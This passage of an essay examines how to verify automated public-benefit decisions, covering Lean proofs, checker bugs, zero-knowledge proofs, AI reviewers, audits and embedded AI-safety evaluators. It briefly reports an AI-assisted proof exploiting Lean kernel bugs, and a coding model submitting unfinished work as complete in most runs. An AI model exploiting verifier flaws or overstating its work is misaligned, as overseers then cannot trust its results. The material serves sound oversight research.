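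Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would believe that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

Reading a formal statement can take a long time. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. In November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

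The agency is in a better position than the mathematicians because one statement of the savings rule covers a million claims, whereas every theorem needs its own formal statement. It can therefore justify having several lawyers spend a week on the rule. They should ask whether someone with exactly 16,000 qualifies, whose savings count, and what happens when a balance is missing. Eigner and colleagues note a similar problem with missing values in Lean, which gives one undefined quantity the value zero and so makes it look as if it exists. If the agency's rule treated a missing balance as zero, the software would pay claimants whose bank records it had failed to find, and every derivation would still pass.

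A formal proof can also reach the right conclusion with a different argument from the one in the text. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation and returned a valid proof, so the code was no evidence for the original argument. They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Lean code proves the theorem, but one estimate in the written paper is stronger than anything they found in the code.

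The agency has to give claimants reasons, so the checker should test the grounds in each letter as well as the outcome. Suppose a letter tells a woman that her savings are too high, but the checker approved the refusal because she lives outside the district. The refusal is correct, but she will waste her appeal arguing about her savings.

Another program could compare the formal rule with the statute, but a match would only be evidence that the translation is correct. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and statutes are about as ambiguous. Their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't stop a lawyer from settling what one section means. Somebody with authority still has to choose between the possible readings.

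### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and it also passed an older version of nanoda, a separate checker by a different programmer, because of a second, unrelated bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, concludes that a second checker still helps, since the false proof needed two bugs at once. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is more sceptical. Its author knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one had missed.

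Multiplying two checkers' small probabilities of failure is misleading when a person or model may be searching for a proof that both wrongly accept. Two rare, unrelated bugs would almost never affect the same proof written in good faith, but in Kumar's proof, the expression that the kernel failed to inspect was one that the old version of nanoda accepted.

Lean's developers have since added more checkers. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent, assuming that a standard form of set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the compiler that turns its code into a working program. The official kernel also had to check the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised the work, describes how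 mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

A checker for a savings rule is far simpler than Lean's kernel, so it has fewer places for a bug. The agency should still have someone other than its vendor write the checker.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

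A claimant cannot run the agency's checks herself if the software is secret. Agencies sometimes have a good reason for secrecy. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023) explain in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that regulators who disclose their algorithmic tools risk making them easy to get around. A tax office that published the signs it uses to detect fraud would teach people to avoid them. Publishing a program also does not prove that the agency used it in a particular case.

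*Accountable Algorithms* proposes a method that avoids both problems. It starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency computes a short string of characters from a file and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the file from it, and the agency cannot later produce a different file that matches. At the benefits agency, the method would go like this:

1. Before deciding any claims under a new rule, the agency publishes commitment A, to its program.
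2. For each claim, it publishes commitment B, to the claimant's data, and commitment C, to the outcome.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the program in A, run on the data in B, produces the outcome in C. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more.
4. Anyone who wants to can check the proof, without seeing the program or the data.
5. If the claimant sues, the court can order the agency to open the envelopes and see whether the contents match.

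The third step is needed because an agency could otherwise put nonsense in its envelopes, and nobody would find out until a court opened them. Kroll and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sales contractor who proves that she has paid enough tax on her sales without revealing her prices.

With these proofs, an official could not secretly apply a harsher rule to one family, or change the rule after a complaint and claim it had always been that way. The agency could also prove facts about the rule, such as that a claimant would have got the same result if her gender had been different.

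The method is especially useful for lotteries, such as a draw for public housing. Without it, an official could rerun the draw until a relative won, and no one could tell from the published code. *Accountable Algorithms* suggests deriving the whole draw from one starting number. This number combines a secret number that the agency committed to beforehand with numbers that applicants write on their forms. Neither side then controls the draw, and anyone with the starting number can repeat it.

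None of this shows that the rule is fair. Robodebt's averaging formula could have passed the check for every debt, because the department applied it consistently. The proof also assumes that the data in B are correct, so it would not catch a misread bank balance. The agency could reduce that problem by giving each claimant the key to her own envelope, so she could compare its contents with her bank statement.

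The rules for a benefit should be public anyway, since they are law. The main value of zero-knowledge proofs for the agency is that outsiders could check a million decisions without reading people's bank records.

### What the proofs cost

Proving that a program compared two numbers correctly takes little computing, but proving that a language model ran correctly takes much more. *Sable* (2026) reports that such a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At $2.50 an hour for the processor, a proof costs 6.4 cents for a text of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and 28 cents for 16,000. If the proof for each of the agency's claims cost 6.4 cents, a million proofs would cost $64,000, far less than the salaries of 104 reviewers, and would keep about three processors busy all year.

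The computing time a proof needs depends on the model's size, measured in parameters, the numbers learned in training. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's parameters, so it would not suit an agency that must keep its model secret. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps each piece of its proof to a few kilobytes, but it extrapolates, rather than measures, its timings at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

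*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about how a model was trained, covers models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, proving each 512-token test took 131 seconds, on top of roughly two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the model. Proving time rose only about eightfold for a model 104 times larger. The leading commercial models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, though their developers do not publish the sizes, so an agency that wants proofs today may have to use a smaller, less capable model.

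### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read a claimant's account of her job search and give an opinion on whether she made "reasonable efforts" to find work, a question that formal checks and cryptography cannot settle. It can also check the original bank statement and find that the software misread it.

The evidence on how well AI reviewers do this is mixed. The best model in Canale's experiment with company projects got nearly every individual review right. But Eigner and colleagues mention a project that translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relied mainly on AI to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements. ChatGPT took under four minutes to find the gap between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code, after Bastounis and colleagues told it which lemma worried them. This shows that ChatGPT could confirm a suspicion, but not how many gaps it would have found on its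 own.

A model's submission of work as finished is particularly weak evidence that the work is correct. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports 1,750 runs of four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

These figures come from company projects, mathematics and programming, so the agency has to measure its reviewer's accuracy on its own claims. Overall agreement is the wrong measure because 99% of the agency's decisions are right, so a reviewer that approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches no errors. Two such reviewers would also agree with each other perfectly. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, so a random test set of 100 would contain about two defective outputs. Missing one of them would change the measured detection rate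 by 50 percentage points. She suggests a stratified test set with equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective outputs.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

An agency might add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. Suppose there are 10,000 wrongful refusals and each reviewer misses 10% of them. The first misses 1,000. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10% of those 1,000, and 100 errors get past both. But if their mistakes overlap and the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 600 get past both.

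Both rates are assumed, and testing the reviewers separately would not show whether their mistakes are related, because each misses 10% in either case. The agency has to give both reviewers the same known errors and count how many neither catches. With 200 planted errors, it should expect about two if their mistakes are unrelated and about 12 if they overlap this much.

A machine checker's mistakes probably overlap somewhat with those of the system it checks. In Yorke's study, different set-ups of one model often agreed with each other against the human coders. Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but they have probably learned from much of the same text. Eigner and colleagues note that even independently written programs are known to fail in correlated ways. They recommend using tools that work on different principles, but acknowledge that they are assuming this helps.

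### Sending doubtful cases to people

With several machine checks running, people can concentrate on the cases that need them. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, proposes three levels of review for AI-generated science: automated checks for everything, human review of flagged items and a random sample, and full human review where the stakes are high. Low confidence or an unusual result would trigger a human check. For the benefits agency, that could mean sending a claim to a caseworker if:

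- the formal check fails, or a fact it needs is missing;
- the rule has two plausible readings that give different results;
- either AI reviewer objects to the decision;
- a wrongful refusal would be disastrous;
- a random draw picks it.

The second condition comes from Eigner and colleagues, whose system checks both readings of an ambiguous claim separately and leaves the choice between them to a person. In their test, one reading of an ambiguous mathematical claim was true and the other false. At the agency, a statute might refer to savings "at the date of claim", which could mean the day the woman started her form or the day she submitted it. If her savings were below the limit on both days, the ambiguity makes no difference and the software can decide, but if they were over it on only one, a caseworker has to decide. The agency should then publish which day counts, because otherwise different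 caseworkers will choose different days.

Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of the errors, their misses overlap as much as in the example above, and each wrongly objects to 1% of the 990,000 correct decisions. If their false alarms are unrelated, the two reviewers together flag about 29,100 claims, of which 9,400 are real errors. Checking these claims at ten minutes each would take 4,850 hours, or the work of three full-time human reviewers.

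If those reviewers catch 80% of the real errors and overturn 1% of the correct decisions, about 2,700 wrong decisions remain, compared with 11,900 when people review every claim with the same rates.

The random draw is included because the other conditions cannot catch a case that every tool misreads in the same way. Suppose the software that extracts figures from bank statements reads 1,840 as 18,400. The formal check confirms that 18,400 is over the limit, and the zero-knowledge proof confirms that the program ran correctly on that figure. If the AI reviewers get the extracted figure instead of the original statement, they approve the refusal too. The checks all agree and no confidence score drops, so the claim looks the same as one that was correctly refused.

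Eigner and colleagues try to prevent this by making every tool work from the original claim rather than another tool's version of it. At the agency, each reviewer would read the bank statement directly. That helps with extraction errors, but it would not have helped the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems, because the original form was misleading. A caseworker who drew his file at random and phoned him might discover that.

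### Whether reviewers are still in short supply

Machine checking may not solve the shortage of reviewers, even if it lets three people do the work of 104. Naito, whose model compares the load on reviewers with their capacity, disagrees with the general claim that AI can verify AI. An AI reviewer makes mistakes, so somebody has to verify it too. A person who approves decisions relying only on an untested checker is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

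That is right about untested checkers, but a checker can be tested on a sample of what it reads, and the sample need not grow with volume. The number of flagged claims does grow with volume. If volume rose by 30% a year and the flagging rates stayed the same, the agency would need 104 reviewers instead of three in about 13 years. Machine checking therefore delays the need for that many reviewers for a long time, and benefit claims are unlikely to grow that fast for so long.

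Naito also divides a reviewer's work into triage (working out what kind of statement an output makes), judgement and response. AI can take over much of the judgement, but it does less to reduce the work of responding, because each confirmed error may still need a corrected payment, a letter and perhaps a phone call. Better checking may increase that work by finding more errors.

His argument leaves out fields where a mechanical check can show that an output is correct. Such a check can largely settle savings claims, provided the bank data are right, but not refusals based on "reasonable efforts". Mathematics is in between, because Lean can check a proof of any length but few people can confirm the formal statements. OpenAI could publish hundreds of results in a day partly because it left that confirmation to others.

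Volume can also cancel out gains in accuracy. If both AI reviewers miss 600 wrongful refusals in a million claims, they miss 6,000 in ten million at the same rate. Naito argues that where errors do serious harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate. He proposes limiting how much work enters review by requiring people to give time in exchange for long or complicated submissions and by capping reviewers' hours. A patent office might do that, but a benefits agency can hardly ration applications from people who need the money for rent. It can, however, reassess existing recipients less often.

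## Opening the verification process to independent inspection

The benefits agency could plant wrong cases, redo samples, run machine checks on every claim and publish excellent results, but outsiders would still have only its word for them. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals published high accuracy rates for years, and they proved unreliable. Someone judging the agency can find out how open its checks are by asking six questions:

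1. What records exist?
2. Who may see them?
3. Who chooses and pays the inspector?
4. Who can delay or cut the inspector's report?
5. Can an outsider repeat the check and get the same result?
6. What happens after a bad finding?

She should also ask who last inspected the agency, and when, because a right to inspect protects nobody if no one uses it.

### What records exist

Inspectors depend on records made at the time. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a decision process reviewable if the people who run it keep the records that others need to assess it. They take the idea from English administrative law, where judges mostly examine how an official made a decision rather than whether the result was right. Judges ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got the facts right, and made the decision herself. A judge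 can ask much the same about software without understanding the model, by checking which factors the designers chose, what data they trained it on, and what data went into a particular decision.

The framework covers four stages. The examples in the right-hand column are for the benefits agency.

| Stage | What it includes | A record the agency should have |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessment, procurement | Minutes of the meeting that approved automatic refusals |
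| Model building | Collecting data, training, testing | The reason developers left out some past claims |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The software version, inputs and letter for each refusal |
| Investigation | Audits, disclosures | Past findings and what the agency changed |

Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often start outside the model, whereas much research on accountability tries to explain how the model works. Robodebt is an example. Its averaging formula was easy to explain, and the most revealing record was the early legal advice from the commissioning stage that cast doubt on the formula.

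Records of use have to show what people actually did, because practice differs from the manual. The benefits agency's manual may give reviewers ten minutes for each file while its logs show they spend 40 seconds. Staff also fail to record things because nobody realised they would matter. Cobbe and colleagues call this unwitting opacity.

An agency can also record too much. An inspector who asks about one faulty rule and gets four million lines of system logs may never find it, and some organisations will send her the logs to keep her from finding it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be accurate, complete and proportionate, as well as relevant and comprehensible to the person who will use them. They deliberately set no fixed list of what to record. This makes the framework adaptable, but it lets the organisation under inspection decide what is relevant.

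Caputo does propose a list, for American agencies. His Model and System Dossier would join the file that courts already examine when someone challenges an agency's action. It would state:

- what the system does, whether people review its outputs, and how often they use their discretion;
- where its data come from and what gaps they have;
- how well it performs, including for different groups;
- how the agency tried to make it fail, and what it found;
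- how the agency monitors it, and what would trigger a review;
- what anyone can reconstruct about an individual decision;
- every change to the system, and the reason for it;
- which officials are responsible;
- what the vendor's contract allows outsiders to see.

A system that sorts the post would need much less paperwork than one that refuses disability benefits. The dossier would be part of the court record, so a claimant's lawyer could challenge a refusal by arguing that the agency never measured errors among people like her client. The possibility of a court challenge matters because US agencies already have to report how they manage the risks of high-impact AI, but often leave out required information.

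### When an update changes the rule

A dossier can go out of date as soon as the agency updates its software, because a retrained model can change who gets paid while the text of the rule stays the same.

Caputo would require an agency that makes a "material" change to its system to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. A change could be material because it alters how often the system refuses people, which factors drive its decisions, how it treats different groups, or the model's basic design. If the change alters the standard the agency applies in practice, Caputo thinks the agency has amended its rule and must invite public comment, as it would for other amendments.

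The benefits agency could test an update by running last month's 83,000 claims through the old and new versions. If the refusal rate rises from 20% to 20.5%, the update adds 415 refusals a month, or about 5,000 a year. The agency should also count how many individual decisions change, because an update that turns 1,000 awards into refusals and 1,000 refusals into awards gives 2,000 people a different answer without changing the refusal rate.

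Caputo suggests setting thresholds in advance for which updates count as material, but he accepts that this is partly a matter of judgement. An agency that wants to avoid extra work will tend to judge its own updates immaterial, so an outside inspector needs to be able to run the old and new versions herself.

### Who may see the records

Britain's Post Office scandal shows what can happen when records exist but the people who need them can't get them. From 1999, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon data.

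From 2000, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu held most of that evidence. It kept a log of known errors. Its staff could also change branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years. Subpostmasters therefore had to show a fault in a system they couldn't examine.

In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate. Their interim report the next year described two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office later withheld prosecution files that the accountants wanted, and ended their contract in 2015. The subpostmasters' case became much stronger in civil litigation, when their experts could study the error log and Fujitsu's internal fault reports. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament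 quashed hundreds of convictions by statute.

Horizon passes the test on records but fails the one on who may see them. It also fails the next two tests, because the Post Office chose, paid and dismissed its own inspector. Anyone disputing a refusal by the benefits agency should be able to see the log of known faults without first proving that a fault affected their case.

Freedom of information laws are of limited help. Cohen and colleagues point out that the American law's trade secret exemption also covers technical information about tools that agencies buy from private vendors. They add that relying on individual requests has let policymakers avoid deciding what agencies should publish without being asked. They propose a government information commission, and a separate Office of Government Integrity to oversee the government's technical systems and disclose misuse.

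### Who chooses and pays the inspector

New York City law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must have had no part in developing or using the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, since it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. An applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or decided that its managers don't rely on the tool enough for the law to apply.

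The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software assessed them. The law's rule on auditor independence is reasonable, but the law fails to ensure that inspections take place, which is a more basic requirement.

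Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The US securities regulator appoints the board's members, and most of its funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so an accounting firm can't choose a more lenient inspector.

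The results suggest that this second layer is worth having. In 46% of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2023, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% for the four largest US firms. The average audit is probably better than this, because inspectors often pick audits that look risky, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Still, the auditor had signed an opinion in each of these cases, and an investor reading it could not have known that the evidence was insufficient. The inspectors found out because they examined the auditor's working papers instead of relying on its opinion.

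Inspectors can also protect their independence by refusing payment. AI companies have recently started letting outside evaluators work in their offices and examine their safety claims. One such evaluator, the nonprofit METR, has worked inside Anthropic. METR took no money for that assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate.

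In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to step aside, and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. The second objection is harder to answer, because readers can allow for social ties that METR discloses, but a company that can end an inspection has power even over an inspector with no social ties to it, as Second Sight discovered.

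### Who can delay or cut the report

Evaluators have good reasons to want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Similarly, testing a benefits agency's software would not reveal whether anyone reads the error reports.

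An evaluator with inside access sees company secrets, so the company will want some control over what the evaluator publishes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced access similar to an employee's for a six-person METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's terms.

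| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, plus selected tests and documents |
| Payment | None for its autumn assessment, apart from free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Veto over the report | No | No |
| Cuts | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

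OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its six-week pilot does not give it employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the programme as much more restrictive than the pledge. The comparison with OpenAI makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should, because Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and weaker rights to publish.

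Evaluators can limit the damage by publishing the conditions they worked under. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Its uncut report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, has similar rights. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published by Apollo, calls them "meta-transparency". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo reported in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to establish whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

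Delaying publication can be reasonable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is common practice for security flaws. A benefits agency might deserve two weeks to fix a flaw that lets strangers redirect payments. It has a much weaker case for delaying a report on wrongful refusals, since claimants go without money in the meantime. Either way, the agreement should set a date after which the inspector may publish, even if the agency hasn't fixed the problem.

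The PCAOB has a longer delay, keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to its satisfaction. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them. But the PCAOB's public reports also leave out the names of the companies whose audits were deficient, so investors can't tell from the reports whether a company they invested in was affected.

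### Whether an outsider can repeat the check

METR's first assessment under the new arrangement at Anthropic shows how far redactions can limit what outsiders can check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, the main measurement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't redo the analysis to see which choices were best.

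Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. In New York, the main figure in a published bias audit is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. An applicant can redo that division but can't check the counts used to calculate the rates.

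To make its own checks repeatable, the benefits agency would have to keep the version of the software that made each decision, the data as they stood that day, the written standard of correctness, and the random numbers that picked the sample. The agency could use cryptographic commitments to show that it didn't swap the program afterwards.

An inspector could then compare results in two steps. Suppose the agency's caseworkers redid 3,000 claims and reported 15 errors, a rate of 0.5%. The inspector's team redoes its own random sample of 3,000 and finds 30. If both samples came from the same population and both teams were equally good at finding errors, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. Her team then redoes the agency's original 3,000 claims. If it finds about 30 errors there too, the caseworkers missed half of them. If it finds the same 15, the caseworkers checked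 the claims properly, and she should look at how the agency drew the sample.

### What follows from a bad finding

A finding can be correct, public and repeatable without leading to any change. New York's law sets no passing mark for a bias audit, so an employer whose tool selects one group at half the rate of another can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws may apply, but a rejected applicant would have to bring the case.

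In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office should then have told the people it had prosecuted using his evidence, but their lawyers saw the advice only in 2020, during the appeals.

The PCAOB can fine auditors and bar them from auditing listed companies, but for years Chinese authorities kept its inspectors away from firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Access improved when the consequences of refusing it became severe enough. In 2020 Congress passed a law threatening to ban trading in companies whose auditors the PCAOB couldn't inspect, and in 2022 the inspectors got full access. They examined eight audits by two large firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

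AI companies face much weaker consequences under their agreements with evaluators. The evaluators can publish criticism, but the companies decide what to do about it. In Illinois, large developers of advanced AI will at least no longer choose whether to be inspected. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. New York City also required audits, but few appeared. When the Illinois audits begin, it will be worth asking who picks the auditors and what a company must do after a bad report.

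Courts can impose consequences on public agencies, but cancelling every decision by a faulty benefits system could throw millions of correct awards into doubt. Caputo suggests that courts often leave the decisions in force while the agency corrects the fault, but cancel them where the system systematically refused eligible people. If a court learned that the benefits agency's software miscounted a partner's savings, it could order the agency to rerun every refusal involving a partner and leave the 800,000 awards in place. The agency shouldn't wait for a court, though. It can announce in advance that it will suspend the software if an inspector finds errors above a set level.

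### Secrecy, and access in tiers

Agencies and companies object that openness helps people cheat, exposes trade secrets and endangers personal data. Each objection is valid for some records, but none justifies closing the whole process.

Cheating is a serious risk where the system looks for signs of fraud, but a claimant who learns the savings limit still has to spend or hide money to get under it. Inspected organisations can cheat as well. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine and revised the working papers for those audits. Until decisions are final, the benefits agency's staff must not know which claims an inspector will pick.

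Trade secrets can protect a vendor's legitimate investment, but they can also keep a person from understanding her own case. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how software calculated a rent subsidy because a private company owned the system. Caputo proposes letting courts and the challenger's experts see the protected material under an order not to disclose it. He adds that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights. An agency can avoid much of the problem by writing inspection rights into the purchase contract.

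The concern about personal data is the strongest of the three. A full record of a million benefit claims would include illnesses, debts and addresses, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that police or surveillance programmes might want it. They propose recording only what reviewers need, restricting who can open the record, and logging everyone who does.

All this supports tiered access. At the benefits agency, the public could see the rules, the error rates, the change log and a summary of each inspection. A claimant could also see everything about her own claim. Approved inspectors would get the software and a sample of claims with the names removed, and a court could see everything.

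METR's work shows that the middle tier can be useful. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on an earlier review, in which METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what such access can reveal. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not have noticed the difference without an inspector who had seen the private version.

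The weak point is deciding which tier a record belongs in. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. That is reassuring, but it depended on the companies' restraint. If the benefits agency classifies its own records, it will tend to mark embarrassing ones confidential. A court or an information commission, like the one Cohen and colleagues propose, should settle disputes.

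### Documents that leave applicants guessing

Even records that anyone can download may be of little use to the people a system affects. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared what Canada's immigration department published about its visitor visa software with what applicants wrote online.

The software sorts applications by complexity and can approve some applicants' eligibility by itself. Officers make every refusal and every final decision, without seeing the software's analysis. The department published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. It also published a review by the National Research Council, another federal body. The reviewers praised the model, a decision tree whose steps people can follow, and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear". They suggested trying more complex models, but the department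 kept this kind so that it could explain the results.

This is a good record by the standards of most governments. It is adequate on the question of what records exist, and experts from outside the department examined the model. But only nine of the 65 risk questions required a long written answer, and the department has not published many of the supporting documents, including those on bias testing. An outsider can therefore read that the tests took place but can't repeat them.

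The assessment had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and looked closely at those on visitor visas, about 5% of the total. One user asked whether the C$1,500 a friend had reported having was not enough for a layover of about four hours in Canada. An officer had refused the friend a transit visa, partly because his finances were "insufficient" for the trip. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and was afraid that another refusal would count against them later. Other users advised people in similar positions to show that they owned property or had a job to return to, and estimated waiting times from one another's cases.

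Reddit users are not typical applicants, and people who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post. There is also a simpler explanation for much of the confusion than the one Das and colleagues emphasise, which is that the published documents describe the software, while the applicants mostly wanted to know why an officer had refused them. Even a perfect explanation of the decision tree would not have told them. By Cobbe and colleagues' tests, the documents may be relevant and comprehensible to an auditor but neither relevant nor comprehensible to a traveller.

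The benefits agency could make the same mistake by publishing a long dossier while still sending claimants one-word letters. To check, it can give 50 refused claimants their letters and the public documents, then ask each which fact decided the claim and what evidence would change the result. If most can't answer, the agency needs to write a separate explanation for claimants.

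## Letting people challenge decisions, and finding out whether they accept the process

A woman who knows which fact decided her benefits claim can check whether it is true. If it isn't, she still needs a way to get the agency to correct the decision. Her appeal can also reveal a fault that has harmed other people, but they will get their money only if the agency looks for them.

### What a claimant needs

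She needs to know that a machine decided her claim. Her letter could state that software refused it and that no official has read it. This would alert her to possible mistakes, such as a match with a stranger's bank account, and to the rights she may have under British or EU law because the decision was automated.

She also needs reasons specific enough to dispute. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) traces the duty to give reasons in European administrative law to people's need to challenge decisions in court. The reasons must therefore cite the law and the facts relevant under it, not the mathematics of a model. The paper's example is a Danish benefit for parents who lose earnings while caring for a seriously ill child. If the municipality decides that an illness is not serious enough, the parent needs to know how it applied the legal test to that illness.

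If the benefits agency tells the woman only that her savings are too high, there is little she can check. If its letter tells her that she had 18,400 in a particular account on 3 March and that the limit is 16,000, she can look at her statement and see that the balance was 1,840.

Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test", under which an agency may use machine-written decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from decisions written by people. Language models have made this test much easier to pass since 2019. A fluent letter may still give a reason that played no part in the software's decision, so the agency has to check the reason separately.

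The reviewer must be able to change the result. Abiri adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the records, and that the organisation under challenge should not choose which cases reviewers hear. Under EU law, independent bodies can hear disputes between users and online platforms, but the platforms only have to engage with the rulings in good faith, not follow them, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

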